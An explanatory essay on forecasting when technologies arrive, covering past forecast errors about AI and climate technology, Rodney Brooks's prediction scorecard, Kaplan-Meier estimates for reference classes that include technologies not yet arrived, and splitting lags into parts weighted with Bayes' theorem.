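The same experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

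Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Since then, forecasters have raised their expectations of AI but have struggled to keep up with its progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts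 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

AI scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into small, game-like worlds without explaining the rules or the aim. People can solve all of them, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but leading AI models scored under 1% when the test was launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, though it needed a special setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

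Scores depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. But even 62.7% is a huge rise in about six months, and a forecaster in March would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

The recent underestimates mostly concern AI's performance on tests, while the overestimates concern products that someone has to build, pay for or try on patients. A single correction for optimism or pessimism would therefore improve some forecasts and make others worse.

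### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who proposed the four time scales, has scored his own forecasts every year since he published them on 1 January 2018. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the forecasts had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

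In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so Brooks considers this prediction safe.

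A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the technology comes early, and it succeeds even if the technology never comes. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence against the enthusiasts of 2018, but it doesn't show that he can tell how long things will take. His predictions that something would happen *by* a given year are a better test of that, and some have gone badly. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused their flights. He also thinks his forecast that some major city will close a district to human drivers by 2031 is in serious danger of failing.

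Brooks erred in the other direction by not foreseeing how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. It flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches eight years later. He did predict that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that idea. But he admits he didn't know what it would be and was lucky with the date.

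Brooks also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a prediction. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that lets riders choose their pick-up point before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo seems to offer this already. Brooks leaves the prediction open, apparently because Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car that gets into difficulty. Yet he accepts such services when judging his prediction about 50 cities, and by that standard he would have to mark the 2032 prediction wrong.

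### Reference classes and censored cases

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. The forecaster should choose the class, and the start and end points for measuring each lag, before looking at the lags themselves, since the lag for driverless cars alone can be anywhere from 8 to 49 years depending on the points chosen. The causes of delay in the past cases should also resemble those in the new one. Kahn and Wiener's results suggest that a class mixing computing with medicine would be a poor guide to either.

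Most published lags, including those for drugs and for the adoption of technologies across countries, come only from successes. They leave out technologies that have not arrived yet, such as fusion power. These cases are called censored because a forecaster knows only the minimum length of their lag.

A list made in advance avoids this problem because it includes the failures. Fewer than half of the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed in 1967 had arrived by 2000, so the median wait was more than 33 years, whether or not the rest ever arrive.

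Suppose a forecaster has found ten comparable technologies. Six arrived after 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years, an average of 27.5 years. The other four still have not arrived after 10, 20, 30 and 50 years. Counting those four as if they had arrived today would not raise the average, which would still be 27.5 years for all ten.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Whenever a technology arrives, the forecaster works out what fraction of the cases still under observation it represents. The share that has not arrived by time *t* is

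*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one bracket for each arrival time up to *t*. Here *d* is the number of arrivals at that time, and *n* is the number of technologies that had neither arrived nor dropped out of view just before it. A technology that has waited 20 years so far counts in *n* up to year 20 and then drops out, because nobody knows what will happen to it in year 21. If an arrival and a dropout fall in the same year, the arrival comes first.

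| Year | Under observation | Arrivals | Calculation | Share not yet arrived | Drops out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | – | 100% | 1 |
| 15 | 9 | 1 | 100% × 8/9 | 89% | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 89% × 7/8 | 78% | 1 |
| 25 | 6 | 1 | 78% × 5/6 | 65% | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 65% × 4/5 | 52% | 1 |
| 35 | 3 | 1 | 52% × 2/3 | 35% | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 35% × 1/2 | 17% | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | – | 17% | 1 |

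The median is year 35, the first year in which the share falls to half or less. Counting the technologies that are still missing adds seven and a half years to the estimate.

The table also helps with a technology that is already part of the way there. Suppose a new case has waited 20 years. Subtracting 20 from 27.5 would suggest another seven and a half years. But 78% of the class had not arrived by year 20 and 35% had not by year 35, so the chance that the new case arrives within the next 15 years is

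1 − 35/78 ≈ 55%

and its median remaining wait is 15 years.

However, ten cases are very few. If the technology still missing after 30 years arrived tomorrow, the median would drop from 35 years to 30. The method also assumes that a technology still missing after 20 years has the same prospects as the others had at that age. This is wrong if some are impossible, or if technologies now spread faster than they used to. The last 17% in the table depends on a single technology still missing after 50 years, which may be about to arrive or may remain undeveloped, as human hibernation has.

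### Forecasting by parts

Forecasting from a reference class assumes that the causes of delay stay the same. AI might change some of these causes but not others, so it makes sense to split the lag by cause and consider each part separately.

Suppose a hypothetical medical technology had a historical lag of 40 years. Research labour (the work that more or faster researchers could have sped up) took 15 years, waiting for complements took 5, clinical trials took 7 and adoption took 13. If part *i* lasted *L*ᵢ years and now goes *s*ᵢ times as fast, the new total is the sum of *L*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ.

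| Part | History repeats | Faster research | Broad acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complements | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Trials | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Adoption | 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| **Total in years** | **40** | **26.5** | **12** |

A tenfold speed-up in research labour cuts the lag by a third. A hundredfold speed-up would save only another 16 months, and even instant research would leave a lag of 25 years. Halving adoption time saves six and a half years. A forecaster who has already assumed a large speed-up in research should therefore put the remaining effort into adoption, where a mistake would change the forecast more. The error in Cotra's model was in the part that had received the least attention.

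The boldest assumption in the last column is that complements are developed ten times faster. This is plausible if the missing complements are software or data, but much less so if they are factories or power stations. Halving trial and adoption times is less extreme, because much trial time goes on enrolment and gaps between phases, and some products spread quickly on existing infrastructure.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. If researchers have already finished their part, a new case still has 25 years to go at historical speeds, and faster research would not shorten that time.

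### Weighting the scenarios

The three totals become forecasts only when someone decides how likely each scenario is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, but its summary gives no probabilities. A forecaster has to supply them, and should leave some probability for the technology never arriving.

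The weights in the first column below are invented. They imply a 20% chance of arrival within 12 years, 60% within 26.5 and 90% within 40. These probabilities are more useful than an average would be, because one scenario has no arrival date and so an average can't be calculated.

New evidence should move the weights according to how much likelier it is in one scenario than in another. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

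new weight ∝ old weight × chance of seeing the evidence in that scenario

Suppose trials of ordinary drugs start to take half as long. The forecaster thinks the chance of seeing this within a few years is 80% under broad acceleration and 20% in the other scenarios. Multiplying each scenario's weight by the chance under that scenario, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the last column.

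| Scenario | Lag | Old weight | Chance of shorter trials | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad acceleration | 12 years | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Faster research | 26.5 years | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| History repeats | 40 years | 30% | 20% | 19% |
| Never arrives | None | 10% | 20% | 6% |

One sign has raised the chance of arrival within 12 years from 20% to 50%. A perfect score on a puzzle test would raise it much less. If such a score has a 90% chance of occurring in both of the faster scenarios and a 50% chance in the other two, the weight on broad acceleration rises only from 20% to 24%, because the score provides no evidence about trials or adoption.

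The most useful signs are therefore specific to one part of the lag:

- **Research labour:** AI invents methods that still work at full scale, without people choosing the approach. Epoch AI's failed attempt to get models to match a recent training technique is an early test of this.
- **Complements:** Builders finish laboratories, power stations and chip factories sooner. Announcements of spending are weaker evidence.
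- **Trials:** The time from a drug's first human trial to approval falls across many diseases, and not only in an emergency such as COVID-19.
- **Adoption:** People use the technology for a growing share of their working hours, and output per hour rises in several ordinary industries. The number of users can rise long before either.

In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated how large AI's effects would be by 2040. On their scale, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. They gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's. Their average rating had risen by 0.2 of a level over the previous nine months, and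 superforecasters' by about 0.4. The experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, so many of them seem to expect very large effects by 2040 without it.

It would help to know whose weights to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that the long-range forecasts of people who do well can count for more. In an earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, his own forecasts and those of the prediction website Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters at a rival site underestimated AI progress the most.

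It is unclear whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks up to 2100. For now, short-range milestones are more useful for testing a particular part of a forecast than for deciding whose date for AGI to believe.

### Where the method fails

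Adding up the parts assumes that each begins when the previous one ends. If builders had supplied the complements while the trials were running, the historical lag would have been 35 years instead of 40. The sum also leaves out any effect of one part on another, such as slow adoption holding back driverless cars.

The division itself is a judgement. Historians can date a trial precisely, but they can't easily separate the years when researchers were thinking from the years when they were waiting for an experiment. Suppose 5 of the 15 years of research labour were really spent waiting for cells to grow or animals to age. Tenfold faster labour would then give a total of 31 years:

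10/10 + 5 + 5 + 7 + 13 = 31

Errors in the parts of a forecast don't necessarily cancel out either. Cotra's smaller mistakes were all in the same direction as the large one. A shortage of electricity or a change of government could slow research, complements and adoption together. Weighting whole scenarios accounts for this better than guessing each part separately, but only if the forecaster has thought of the common cause.

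The definition of the technology being forecast can also change. Brooks's predictions about flying cars referred to vehicles that could drive on a road as well as fly. Companies now use the term for electric aircraft that take off vertically and have no wheels. Counting these aircraft as flying cars changes the measured lag, so forecasters need to write down what will count as arrival before they start measuring.

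Reference classes are least helpful when the new case differs from all the old ones in the respect that matters most. No earlier technology has done research, so no set of historical lags can show how much faster research will go when AI does it. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are largely disagreements about history, such as which time frame is appropriate and whether progress accelerates in the long run. Splitting the lag into stages can show where forecasters disagree, though it won't settle those disagreements. For example, two people whose forecasts are 12 and 40 years may agree about trials and differ mainly over adoption.

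The 40 years in the example end when a product is in wide use. Transformative change would also require the economy to reorganise around the product. If that reorganisation took 20 years in the past, the total under broad acceleration is 32 years, or 22 if the reorganisation can be done in half the time. Few technologies have reached this stage, so its length is the hardest to estimate from history.
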